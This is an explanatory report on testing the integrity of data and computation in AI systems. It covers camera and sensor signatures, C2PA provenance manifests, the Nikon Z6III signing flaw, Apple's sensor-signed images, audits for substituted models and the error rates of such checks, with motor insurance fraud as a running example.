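# Verifiable sensors and auditable computation: testing the integrity of data and computation in AI systems

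## What integrity means for data and for computation

In computer security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with data or with its processing. It is one of the field's classic goals, along with confidentiality and availability, and for an AI system it has two parts. Data integrity means that the data are what their source produced, except for authorized, recorded changes. Computational integrity means that the declared program, with the declared model, ran on the declared input and gave the reported output. Someone who sees only the output usually cannot confirm either. Engineers have therefore built mechanisms that produce evidence of integrity: cameras that sign their pictures, public logs, processors that report which software they have loaded, and mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly. These mechanisms differ greatly in how much their evidence establishes and how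 well it has been tested.

A motor insurance claim is a convenient example. A driver photographs a cracked bumper and uploads the picture. The insurer passes it to an AI model, the model estimates the repair cost, and a payment system acts on the estimate. Such arrangements are realistic: the US insurance regulators' association, NAIC, lists damage assessment and help with settlement amounts among insurers' uses of AI. Falsehood can enter at any of these points:

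1. The scene. A real camera may take an honest picture of a staged accident. Allianz UK (2026) received a claim in which fraudsters had staged an accident with a Mercedes that closely resembled one for sale online, and had then changed the numberplate with AI.
2. The file. Someone may alter a genuine photograph after the camera took it. In another Allianz case fraudsters copied a picture of a van from its owner's business page, added a crack to the bumper with AI photo editing, and sent it in with a false repair invoice for about £1,000.
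3. The model. The insurer may pay for one model and get answers from another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of third-party services that claim to resell access to official models, traced 17 such services to 187 academic papers. Close tests of three of them found evidence, at some of the addresses tested, consistent with a false claim about the model.
4. The result. Whoever runs the model can report £4,000 where the model returned £400.

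Insurers' figures cover faked pictures and files, and only the cases they caught. Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233m in 2025 and said a growing number included AI-generated images, but didn't give a count. TechRadar's *'Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud'* reported an analysis by the insurer Zurich and the data firm Quantexa that found AI-made evidence in one in five fake claims. It is unknown how many doctored pictures led to a payment.

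### Data integrity is narrower than truth

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *data integrity* as the absence of unauthorised alteration in storage, during processing and in transit. Under this definition, an insurer's software that is authorised to shrink a photograph before passing it to a model doesn't violate the photograph's integrity. But a later checker can distinguish the resizing from an unauthorised change, such as a painted-in crack, only if the resizing was recorded.

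The definition of integrity does not require data to be true. According to a note in the industrial-control standard ANSI/ISA-99, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, the term concerns the constancy of data values, not what the values represent or whether their source is trustworthy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches New York's weather from a named website. A check can establish that the report came from that site, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, a thermometer in direct sun can give a wrong reading every time, even if it signs each one correctly.

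The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the word more broadly. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), he gives a narrow sense, no tampering in transit or storage, and a broad one, in which data stay correct and accurate from collection to deletion. In a March 2026 talk reported in SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), he said that integrity "is about being correct". In a comment on the 2025 essay, Clive Robinson objected that garbage that arrives unchanged has kept its integrity, and that the problem with AI input is mostly whether it is true. Robinson's point matters for testing a mechanism because a verifier can compare a file with a record of the file, but checking accuracy requires a comparison with the world, for example through a second camera or an adjuster's visit.

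### Computational integrity and the declared program

Allen and colleagues put the problem that computational integrity addresses in one line: "I don't trust that Output = Program (Input)". *Trustworthy Pre-Processing of Sensor Data in Data On-chaining Workflows* (2021) spells out the ways to cheat. A program $P$ takes input data $D$ and auxiliary data $A$ and returns an output:

$$P(D, A) = O$$

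For example, a shipper may have to show that a refrigerated load stayed cold. $D$ is the series of temperature readings, $A$ is the permitted maximum, and $O$ is pass or fail. A dishonest shipper can get a false "pass" by running a different program $P'$, feeding in different readings $D'$, or keeping both and raising the maximum to $A'$. In the insurance case, $A$ would include the instructions to the model and the price list for parts, which are easy to overlook when focusing on the photograph and the model. The motive can be ordinary. Ben-Sasson, Ben-Tov and colleagues (2016), in *Computational integrity with a public random string from quasi-linear PCPs*, mention a party that misreports the output of a computation to lower its tax.

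A program can run correctly and still give a wrong answer. If the declared model mistakes a shadow for a dent, a correct run returns that mistake, and the proof of that run will still be valid. Integrity is also separate from confidentiality and availability. An insurer that leaks the claimant's photograph has breached confidentiality, though the photograph is unaltered. A claims server that is down for a day has an availability problem, even if it computed all its past estimates correctly.

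A provider that substitutes an input $D'$ can pass separate checks of data integrity and computation integrity. For example, a camera may have signed one photograph while the provider proves that it ran the model correctly on another. Both pieces of evidence are valid, but the estimate can't be trusted because nothing links the signed file to the file the model processed.

### Schneier's framework and his call for research

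In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer divide integrity into four areas and give an example and safeguards for each.

| Area | Concern | Example of failure | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Quality and authenticity of incoming data | One mistaken command took Facebook offline worldwide (2021) | Authentication of sources, signatures on sensor data, several input channels |
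| Processing | Correct transformation of inputs into outputs | A control-room process failed to refresh before the US-Canada blackout that hit 55 million people (2003) | Formal verification, cryptographic protection of models, monitoring |
| Storage | Correctness of data in storage and communication | A corrupted database file halted US flight departures (2023) | Cryptographic tamper detection, distributed storage, backups |
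| Contextual | Flow of information according to the norms of its setting | A smart speaker turns family conversation into advertising profiles | Data-governance policies, limits on purpose |

Most of the failures in the table are accidents, because Schneier counts inadvertent mistakes as integrity failures. His framework therefore includes failures that no signature or proof can catch. The same essay lists the Ariane 5 rocket of 1996 among its processing failures. The rocket's software converted a 64-bit velocity value to 16 bits, which caused an overflow and sent the rocket off course. This met the definition of computational integrity above, since the declared program ran on its real input and gave exactly the output that its code dictated. In the essay's Boeing 737 MAX example, the fault was in the input, and a signature on the faulty sensor's reading would still have been valid. Signatures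 and proofs are even further from ensuring contextual integrity, because an unaltered recording can still go to the wrong advertiser.

*The Age of Integrity* calls for research into problems that span data and computation. Schneier asks how to test and measure integrity, how to recover from a breach, and how to "build verifiable sensors with auditable system outputs". He and Ottenheimer later added standardised metrics for certification to the list. They also hold that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist and that what is missing is a change of mind-set. This is hard to reconcile with their request for metrics, because without a measure nobody can say how much integrity a given tool adds.

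### Hashes, signatures, certificates and commitments

Nearly every mechanism relies on a few cryptographic components. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one pixel of the bumper photograph changes about half the bits of its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone who holds the right hash can therefore detect an alteration. But a forger who can replace the file can also replace a hash stored beside it. Harmless recompression also changes the hash as thoroughly as adding a false crack does, so a mismatch proves that the file changed but doesn't prove fraud.

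A digital signature ties the hash to a key holder. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can produce one for a different file. According to NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, the check provides assurance that the data have not changed since the signature was created. A fraudster who adds the crack before signing therefore gets a valid signature.

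A verifier also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder, such as a camera of a certain make. If a thief extracts the private key, the authority revokes the certificate by publishing a notice that the key should no longer be trusted. But a verifier who works offline or with an outdated revocation list will still accept the stolen key. And unless a trusted clock recorded the time of each signature, the verifier cannot distinguish pictures the owner signed before the theft from those the thief backdated.

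A commitment fixes data in advance without revealing them. The usual construction hashes the data $m$ together with a long random value $r$:

$$c = H(r, m)$$

The committing party publishes $c$ and may later "open" it by disclosing $r$ and $m$. It cannot open $c$ to a different $m$, since that would take a second input with the same hash. The random value $r$ keeps $m$ hidden. Without it, anyone could uncover a committed repair estimate below £10,000 by hashing every whole number of pounds in that range. A model provider can commit to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and keep them secret, then produce evidence that the committed model gave each answer. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) calls this pattern "commit-and-prove". Commitments also show that the processed file is the one the camera signed, if the proof of the computation refers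 to the same hash that the camera signed.

### Prover, verifier and root of trust

A prover makes a claim about data or computation, and a verifier checks it. *SafeComp* (2020) describes their exchange with two functions. For a computation $C$ and an input $d$, the function *proof* returns a result and a certificate of correct computation (different from the key certificate above). The function *verify* takes $C$, $d$, the claimed result $r$ and that certificate, and returns true exactly when $C(d) = r$. It must also run much faster than $C$, because otherwise the verifier could just repeat the computation.

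*State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation, groups the methods into replication on several machines, trusted hardware, and proofs. Trusted hardware typically relies on remote attestation, in which a distant machine's hardware signs a statement of which code the machine has loaded. Some proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the prover's secret inputs beyond the correctness of the result.

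Every such chain ends in a root of trust, which the verifier has to accept without checking. This is usually a key in hardware. In the insurance case, it might be the key that the manufacturer placed in the camera's chip. Good design reduces the number of components that must be trusted but does not eliminate them. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Computations with CRISP* (2020) combines data signed by the source with a proof of the computation on them. According to its security argument, the only way for a user to cheat is to tamper with the data before they enter the computation.

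### Soundness error and false rejection rate

The *SafeComp* definition requires a check that never errs, but real checks make two kinds of error. The soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of honest claims that the check rejects. Both figures are needed to judge a check, because one that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero, and one that rejects everything has a soundness error of zero.

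An audit for swapped models makes a good small example. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests a service by its visible answers. It flagged 8 per cent of cases in which the service ran the right model with a slightly different temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The matching entry for a different base model is 0.78, which, read as the share flagged, leaves a soundness error of 0.22. Now suppose that an auditor tests 1,000 services, of which 50 cheat, and that the honest ones behave like the retuned model:

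| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cheating services | 39 | 11 |
| 950 honest services | 76 | 874 |

Two thirds of the 115 alarms fall on honest providers, although the audit judges most honest and most dishonest providers correctly. If the two runs were independent, testing everyone twice and rejecting on any alarm would cut the soundness error to about 0.05 but raise false rejections to about 15 per cent. Cryptographic proofs mostly avoid this trade-off. An honest prover's proof passes every time, barring faults, so designers can reduce the soundness error to around one in $2^{128}$ without rejecting more honest claims.

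Published false-positive rates also depend on which providers count as honest. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts a false positive when the audit rejects a service that runs the claimed model in one reference configuration. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It includes honest providers that run the same model in different ways, and the audit must keep the false-positive rate at or below 0.10 for each of them, with the verdict holding in at least 16 of 20 fresh calibrations. An audit could have a low false-positive rate by the first standard and still fail the second. Detection rates depend just as much on the kind of cheating tested. *API-TAIL* considers a provider that saves money by sending a small fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Most of that provider's answers are genuine, so a detection rate measured on wholesale substitution doesn't show how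 often an audit would catch it. By contrast, the soundness error of a cryptographic proof bounds the chance that any cheating strategy succeeds, within the assumed limits on computing power.

Rejecting genuine evidence as fake also harms people. In *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warns insurers against an overcorrection that slows or wrongly denies legitimate claims. O’Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reported an insurance investigator's concern about real footage being dismissed as synthetic.

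Choosing between two checks depends on how much computation they need and what they require users to trust, as well as on their error rates. Zero-knowledge proofs often demand heavy computation, as *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* notes, while hardware enclaves work on plain data but add trust assumptions and are open to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Some proof systems also need a trusted party to generate their starting parameters. Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2018) set out to remove this need in *Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity*. An insurer that reran every estimate on its own machines would not have to trust an outside chip maker or whoever generated a proof system's parameters, but it would pay for every computation a second time and need a copy of the model, which a provider may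 refuse to hand over.

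## Sensors that sign what they measure

When the insurance claimant photographs the bumper, light falls through the lens onto an image sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electrical charge, and converters turn the charges into numbers, the raw pixel data. Each cell sits behind a coloured filter and records only one colour, so the raw data is not yet a viewable picture. In a conventional camera, the sensor sends this data over a short internal link to the main processor, which estimates the missing colours at every point (demosaicing), corrects uneven shading from the lens, adjusts brightness and compresses the result. A signature protects the data only from the moment of signing, so what a signed photograph proves depends on where in this process the device signs.

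### Three places to sign

Existing cameras that sign their images mostly do so after the data have left the sensor. Leica and Sony, for example, make cameras that follow C2PA, an open standard for signed records of a file's origin and edits. In these cameras, the sensor sends its data over an internal wire to the main processor, which adds the signature, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos*.

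The wire between the sensor and the processor is a weak point. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) explains that the usual protocol for this connection, MIPI CSI-2, has neither encryption nor authentication in its standard form. Without authentication, the processor cannot verify that pixels came from its own sensor, and it accepts any data in the right format. In an attack called image injection, the attacker bypasses the sensor and attaches a commercially available adapter that converts a computer's video output into CSI-2 signals. The computer plays a synthetic picture of a cracked bumper, the processor handles it like any other picture, and the camera signs it, so the attacker never needs the private key.

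Jang calls the attack straightforward, while PetaPixel cites Fast Company's view that it would be hard but possible. Both may be right, because opening a sealed phone and reaching the sensor's contacts without breaking anything takes skill, but a fraudster has to succeed only once per device. The altered device will then sign any number of pictures.

Signing in a secure chip, or in a secure area of the main one, protects against malware on the device. Jang's design keeps the signing key and the image processing inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the device's software cannot read or alter. Malware that controls the operating system then cannot steal the key or paint a crack into the image before it is signed. Jang notes that the security firm ElcomSoft once extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. But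 if the link from the sensor is unauthenticated, a TEE will sign injected pixels just as an ordinary processor would.

Jang therefore protects the link too. The sensor and the processor first authenticate each other. The sensor then computes a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), from the pixels, a sequence number and a secret key, and attaches it to the image data. The processor holds the same key and rejects data with a wrong tag or a repeated number. The MIPI Alliance, which maintains the protocol, has standardised similar protection, chiefly for driver-assistance cameras in cars. Anyone who can check a MAC holds the key and could have produced the MAC themselves, so an outside verifier still depends on the signature from the TEE.

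The remaining option is to put the key and the signing circuit on the sensor itself. Tampering on the link then breaks the signature. However, the manufacturer needs a new sensor, and the signature covers raw data that nobody can view as a picture. Someone has to process the data after it is signed and show that they did so honestly.

| Signing point | How an attacker could still forge the pixels | What the maker must provide |
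|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Inject pixels on the link, take over the camera's software, or extract the key from firmware | A firmware update |
| TEE, ordinary link | Inject pixels on the link | A secure area for the key and the processing |
| TEE, authenticated link | Break into the sensor or the TEE | A sensor and a processor that both support the link protection |
| Sensor | Break into the sensor, or tamper with later processing if nobody verifies it | A new sensor |

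### Nikon's signed forgeries

A camera that signs in its processor can also fail without anyone opening it. In August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, making it the company's first product with C2PA support. About a week later a user, Adam Horshack, got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described the method. Horshack moved a memory card with an unsigned picture into the signing camera and chose the multiple-exposure mode, which merges two frames into one. He selected the picture on the card as the first frame and took the second with the lens cap on. He set the camera to combine the frames in its "Light" mode, which keeps the brighter value at each point. Because the second frame was black, the merged image was the same as the unsigned picture. The camera signed it,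 and the result passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's public verification tool.

That picture was a photograph of a screenshot. Horshack then encoded an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane in Nikon's raw format. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the same mode produced a signed, exact digital copy. The camera's own software treated a file from a memory card as fresh sensor data, so he did not have to steal a key or tamper with the sensor link. If the sensor had done the signing, the signature would have covered only the black frame.

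Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate issued so far. A verifier that honours the revocation rejects genuine pictures along with the forgeries. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other verification sites, which Nikon doesn't control, still accepted the forged images.

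### Apple Reference Image

In September 2026 Apple introduced a camera mode that signs image data on the sensor. The phone first creates a signed "digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable picture (Apple, 2026).

In the factory, each sensor generates its own key pair and never releases the private key, and Apple certifies the public key, according to Sam Gregory's *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). Gregory, of the human-rights group WITNESS, helped with C2PA's study of potential harms and received a briefing from Apple before the launch. The phone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, has its own key. Apple signs a record linking the two keys so that nobody can take a genuine sensor out of one phone and use it to pass off pictures from another device.

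The photographer has to switch the mode on. The sensor then restarts in a state in which its firmware cannot modify the pixels, and it signs the data immediately after capture. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the two signatures as

$$\sigma_S = \mathrm{Sign}_{SK_S}(R \parallel h)$$

$$\sigma_E = \mathrm{Sign}_{SK_E}(H(\sigma_S) \parallel M)$$

The sensor uses its private key $SK_S$ to sign the raw pixels $R$ together with $h$, a hash of timestamp and device information. The Secure Enclave then uses its key $SK_E$ to sign a hash of the sensor's signature together with $M$, the metadata from outside the sensor, such as focal length and zoom. Because the Enclave's signature covers the sensor's, a forger cannot move one picture's zoom setting to another.

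Apple uses signed timestamps, rather than the phone's clock, to establish when a photograph was taken. The phone fetches a timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average worldwide and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs this timestamp together with the pixels, which proves that the capture came later. After the capture, the phone fetches another timestamp as the upper bound. If the last timestamp before a photograph came at 14:00 and the next at 14:11, the photograph was taken within those eleven minutes. If the phone was offline from 13:00 until 09:00 the next day, the window is twenty hours wide. An owner can widen the window by staying offline but cannot make it exclude the true time. For an insurer, the lower bound is probably more useful, because it can show that a picture was not taken before the policy began.

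Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* describes the fallbacks Apple uses when a timestamp fails. Apple replaces a bad lower bound with 31 March 2026, since the feature did not exist before then, and a missing upper bound with the time of development.

To develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested cloud service. The servers check both signatures, the pairing of sensor and phone, and the timestamps. They then do only basic processing (demosaicing, lens correction, tone mapping and compression) and return a JPEG with Apple's signature. All reference images carry the same signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from one phone. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. Once it is gone, nobody can recheck the sensor's signature,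 and the root of trust for the JPEG is Apple's signing service. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that, according to developers, the promise of anonymity also depends on Apple's cloud.

Apple has also prepared for forgeries that get through. During development, a neural network scores how closely the raw data match what Apple's sensors physically produce, and Apple keeps a running score for each sensor. It can revoke a single image or every image from one sensor, a much narrower step than Nikon's recall. To do this, Apple keeps a private record linking images to sensors, although, according to Engadget, the service holding the record cannot access the images. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) adds that Apple can refuse further pictures from a suspect sensor.

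Unlike the signatures, the score is a statistical judgement, and it can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a picture. For example, it might reject valid pictures from an honest photographer whose sensor has an unusual fault. Apple keeps the model's workings private, and Gregory finds this defensible because publishing them would help attackers. Outsiders can therefore measure the model's errors only by experiment, and they have had little time to do so because the phones went on sale on 18 September 2026.

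### The ETH Zurich signing chip

A group led from ETH Zurich has published more detail about its own signing sensor. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that measures voltage, which the researchers used to record the electrical activity of heart muscle cells in a culture dish. Press coverage presented the sensor as a way to certify photographs, but the prototype is not a camera.

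The chip splits its recording into blocks and hashes each block together with the hash of the previous one:

$$\mathrm{hash}_n = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{data}_n \parallel \mathrm{hash}_{n-1} \parallel \mathrm{flag}_n)$$

Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone removes a block from the middle, the next block no longer matches the one before it. A flag marks the first block after a reset. Instead of a previous hash, this block contains a recent value from a public blockchain. Nobody could have known that value earlier, so it sets the earliest possible time for the recording. The chip signs each hash, and the researchers' software publishes the signature on the blockchain, which sets the latest possible time. In a trial on 6 August 2021, the chip recorded two blocks, about 20 seconds of data, and the researchers could prove that the recording took place between 14:34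 and 14:40.

The overhead of signing is modest at this scale. The whole chip measures 3 by 3.8 millimetres in an old 180-nanometre process, and the signing circuit takes up a comparatively large part. The sensor produces one megabit per second, so each 10.24-second block contains 10.24 million bits. Each block gets two 1,024-bit signatures, one with a key that the user can set and one with a key wired into the chip. The chip computes the first in under half a second. Together, the signatures add only 0.02 per cent to the data. Signing doesn't delay the recording, because the data can leave the chip before the signature is ready.

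A video camera may produce more than a thousand times as much data. Cardes and colleagues conclude that signing 60 blocks a second at gigabit rates "appears feasible" with modern manufacturing, based on a complexity analysis rather than a measurement. Apple's phone at least shows that a commercial image sensor can sign still pictures.

Cardes and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype demonstrates the mechanism but would not withstand an attacker. The chip cannot generate its own keys, so its designers know them and could sign fakes. It has no defence against reverse engineering, and nothing ties a published key to a particular chip. A permanent counter would make it harder to drop blocks unnoticed than the reset flag does. In an image sensor built from stacked chips, the signing circuit would have to sit on the chip that converts charges into numbers. Otherwise an attacker could separate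 the chips and feed in false analogue signals, though this would take a cleanroom and thousands of microscopic connections.

### New sensors or new firmware

Apple criticises C2PA-based systems because they attach provenance data only after capture. Viewers can then miss a compromise anywhere in the editing chain, and the record may link a photographer in danger to a device or a name. Apple also objects to timestamps from a device's general operating system. The Nikon case supports the first objection.

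The main argument for the open standard is that more people can use it. Manufacturers can add C2PA to cameras that people already own, as Nikon did, whereas signing on the sensor requires new hardware. Apple's version works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It was unavailable in China at launch, and buyers in the EU cannot capture reference images, according to Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026). An insurer that accepted only pictures signed on the sensor would reject photos from nearly all of its honest customers.

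Where a device signs is also a separate choice from the format in which it reports the result, and the dispute confuses the two. Jang's design authenticates the sensor link and still produces a C2PA file. Cardes and colleagues write that their signatures could be combined with any other certificate system. A manufacturer could therefore sign on the sensor and put the evidence into a C2PA record that other companies' software can read. Apple's strongest objection applies much more to the cameras on sale than to the C2PA standard.

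### False scenes and false signals

None of these designs verifies that the scene in front of the lens is real. In a recapture attack, a fraudster displays a synthetic picture of the bumper on a good monitor and photographs it with a genuine signing phone. The sensor accurately records the light from the monitor, and every signature is valid. InfoQ reported that developers raised this possibility about Apple's system. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for recaptured screens, although makers of verification apps have checked for them for some time. Cardes and colleagues expect that a modern sensor's resolution and sensitivity would reveal the recapture, but they report no test of this.

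When a camera photographs a monitor, the monitor's pixel grid can interfere with the sensor's grid and produce wavy patterns, and the glass may reflect the room. An attacker can make these traces less visible by choosing a finer screen, darkening the room or defocusing slightly. Some of Sony's professional cameras therefore also record depth information with the picture, and Sony's verification service uses it to judge whether the lens faced a solid scene or a flat surface. Neither Sony nor an independent laboratory appears to have published how often this check errs. It could plausibly err in both directions, because an honest photograph of a document or a painting also shows a flat surface, and a forger could print the false picture on a curved surface.

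Depth data does not help detect a staged scene, such as the arranged Mercedes accident in the Allianz case, because the car is solid and the damage may be real. *The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, explicitly excludes staged pictures from its threat model.

Other sensors have the same problem, often in a simpler form. The shipper who has to prove that a load stayed cold can put a signing thermometer in an ice box and let the load warm up. A lidar sensor, which many self-driving cars use, measures distance by timing the echo of its own laser pulses:

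$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the time until the echo returns. An attacker who fires a matching pulse at the sensor 100 nanoseconds after it transmits creates a false object 15 metres away. Radar is vulnerable to the same attack with radio waves. A satellite-positioning receiver calculates its location from the arrival times of weak signals from orbit, and a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations. Some satellites authenticate their messages, which stops an attacker from forging them, but the attacker can still shift the calculated position by recording a genuine message and replaying it after a delay.

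Sensors that transmit pulses can detect false echoes by challenge and response. The sensor skips pulses at random and listens during the silence. A true echo cannot arrive when there was no pulse, so any matching signal must come from elsewhere. If the sensor skips one pulse in ten and the attacker keeps transmitting, the chance that the attacker avoids every silence over $n$ pulses is $0.9^n$, or about 0.5 per cent after 50 pulses. This assumes that the attacker can't react in time. An attacker who answers only after detecting a pulse will escape detection, unless the sensor also varies the pulse in a way that takes too long to copy. Thermometers and positioning receivers transmit nothing, so they can't use this method.

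Cardes and colleagues suggest combining sensors, since an attacker would then have to manipulate all their readings consistently. How much this helps depends on how separate the sensors are. If a thermometer and a humidity sensor are in the same ice box, their readings will be consistent even though neither reflects the conditions outside it.

### Measuring a signing sensor

Testers of fingerprint readers and face scanners have dealt with a similar problem for years. A reader may work exactly as designed and still accept a silicone finger. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test for such deceptions, and its two main error rates would suit a signing camera well. For attacks of type $s$,

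$$\mathrm{APCER}_s = \frac{\text{attacks of type } s \text{ that the check accepts}}{\text{all attacks of type } s}$$

$$\mathrm{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine presentations that the check rejects}}{\text{all genuine presentations}}$$

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the soundness error against a single kind of attack, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the false rejection rate.

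Testers should report APCER separately for each attack type, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, a test of a camera's recapture check might use five types of attack (a monitor, a phone screen, a projector, a matt print and a curved print), with 200 attempts for each. If four types succeed twice each and the curved print succeeds 60 times, the average is 6.8 per cent, but an attacker who has found the weakness will use the curved print and succeed 30 per cent of the time. The set of genuine pictures must also include hard cases, such as documents, shop windows and cars with a television screen in view.

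A test also needs many attempts to show that attacks rarely succeed. If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Apple's running score for each sensor should help, as repeated attempts with the same phone could lower the score until Apple revokes that phone's pictures. A test that treats every photograph in isolation would not measure this protection.

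Recapture tests don't measure resistance to injection or key theft, which need separate trials. The cost of these attacks is more informative than the percentage that succeed, because one success may compromise a device permanently. Ryan assumes that extracting secrets from one camera's secure chip would cost more than $100,000, but a laboratory would have to try the attack to confirm this design assumption. No manufacturer appears to have published a full set of such results for a signing camera.

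Ryan's proposal contains one check whose chance of missing a forgery is easy to calculate. Under it, a camera or editing program declares which operations it performed on a picture, such as a change of white balance, and the proposal uses random audits to compare the declaration with the pixels. The audit looks at 100 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Suppose that the picture measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and that a forger has altered one area of 64 by 64, enough to change a character on a distant numberplate. A patch can lie in 3,937 × 2,937 positions, or about 11.56 million. It touches an altered area away from the picture's edge in 127 × 127 of them, or 16,129. The chance that all 100 patches miss is

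$$\left(1 - \frac{16{,}129}{11{,}562{,}969}\right)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The audit thus misses the changed character at least 87 per cent of the time, and somewhat more often in practice, because a patch that touches only a corner of the edit may show nothing suspicious. But all 100 patches miss a larger edit of 640 by 480 pixels only about 3.5 per cent of the time. The auditor would need about 2,150 random patches for a 95 per cent chance of touching the small edit, while 2,961 patches in a regular grid would cover the entire picture.

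## Provenance records for media, datasets and models

A camera's signature stops matching a photograph once someone crops it or a messaging app compresses it. A provenance record adds a new signed entry for each change, so that an insurer, for example, can follow a claimant's photograph from the camera to the claim form. The main open format for such records is Content Credentials, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to write them was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023. Datasets and models also have provenance records, but these are less mature.

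### Inside a C2PA manifest

C2PA calls its basic record a manifest. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a signature. Each assertion is one statement about the file, such as the camera model, an edit or a small preview picture. One of them, the hard binding, contains a hash of the file. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signer signs the claim:

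$$h_F = H(F), \qquad C = \big(H(a_1), \dots, H(a_k)\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{SK}(C)$$

Here $F$ is the part of the file that the binding covers, and $a_1$ is the assertion that contains $h_F$. If someone edits the picture to add a crack to the bumper, it no longer matches $h_F$. If they also replace $h_F$, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim $C$. If they then update that hash, the signature $\sigma$ no longer verifies.

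The hash usually can't cover the whole file, because the manifest sits inside the file and would have to contain its own hash. The signer therefore declares an exclusion range, a set of bytes that the hash skips.

When an editing program crops the photograph, it writes a second manifest with its own hash and signature. This manifest lists the camera's manifest as an "ingredient" and includes a hash of it. The program normally copies the camera's manifest into the new file too, so the insurer can check both signatures. But the insurer can compare only the newest hash with the picture, because the original pixels are gone. It therefore has to trust the program's record that the photograph was only cropped.

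### What a validator can check

A validator, the software that checks a manifest, can place it in one of three increasingly strict states. A *Well-Formed* manifest follows the format. A *Valid* manifest also has a correct signature, made while the signer's certificate was in date. A *Trusted* manifest's certificate must also lead back to an authority on the validator's trust list. A forger can issue their own certificate and produce a Valid manifest for any picture, so an insurer should look for the Trusted state.

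| Statement in the manifest | What the validator can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| This is the signed file | The hash of the covered bytes | That nothing important is in the exclusion range |
| This camera took the picture | The signature and the certificate | That the key is still secret and the camera signs only its own captures |
| The editor only cropped it | That nobody has changed the statement since signing | That the statement is true |
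| The signature dates from 3 May | A timestamp authority's signature, if there is one | That the authority's clock is right |

C2PA also distinguishes statements the signer makes from information the software merely picks up. The signer is responsible only for assertions on a list called "created assertions". A location in the photograph's ordinary metadata isn't attributed to the signer, even if the hash covers it, unless the camera also copies the location into a created assertion.

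Validating a C2PA record doesn't prove that every assertion in it is accurate or that nothing happened before the first signature, as TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains. In the Nikon forgeries, for example, the record began with a false statement from a trusted signer. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks and AI oversight, therefore goes too far in claiming that C2PA's cryptography can assure that signed metadata is accurate.

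### Lost records

The easiest attack on a manifest is to delete it. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the design offers no protection against complete removal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes among the ways a manifest can be lost. Much of this loss is unintentional. A Sony spokesperson told TV Technology that a video can lose its provenance when it is exported, compressed or moved to a system that doesn't support the standard.

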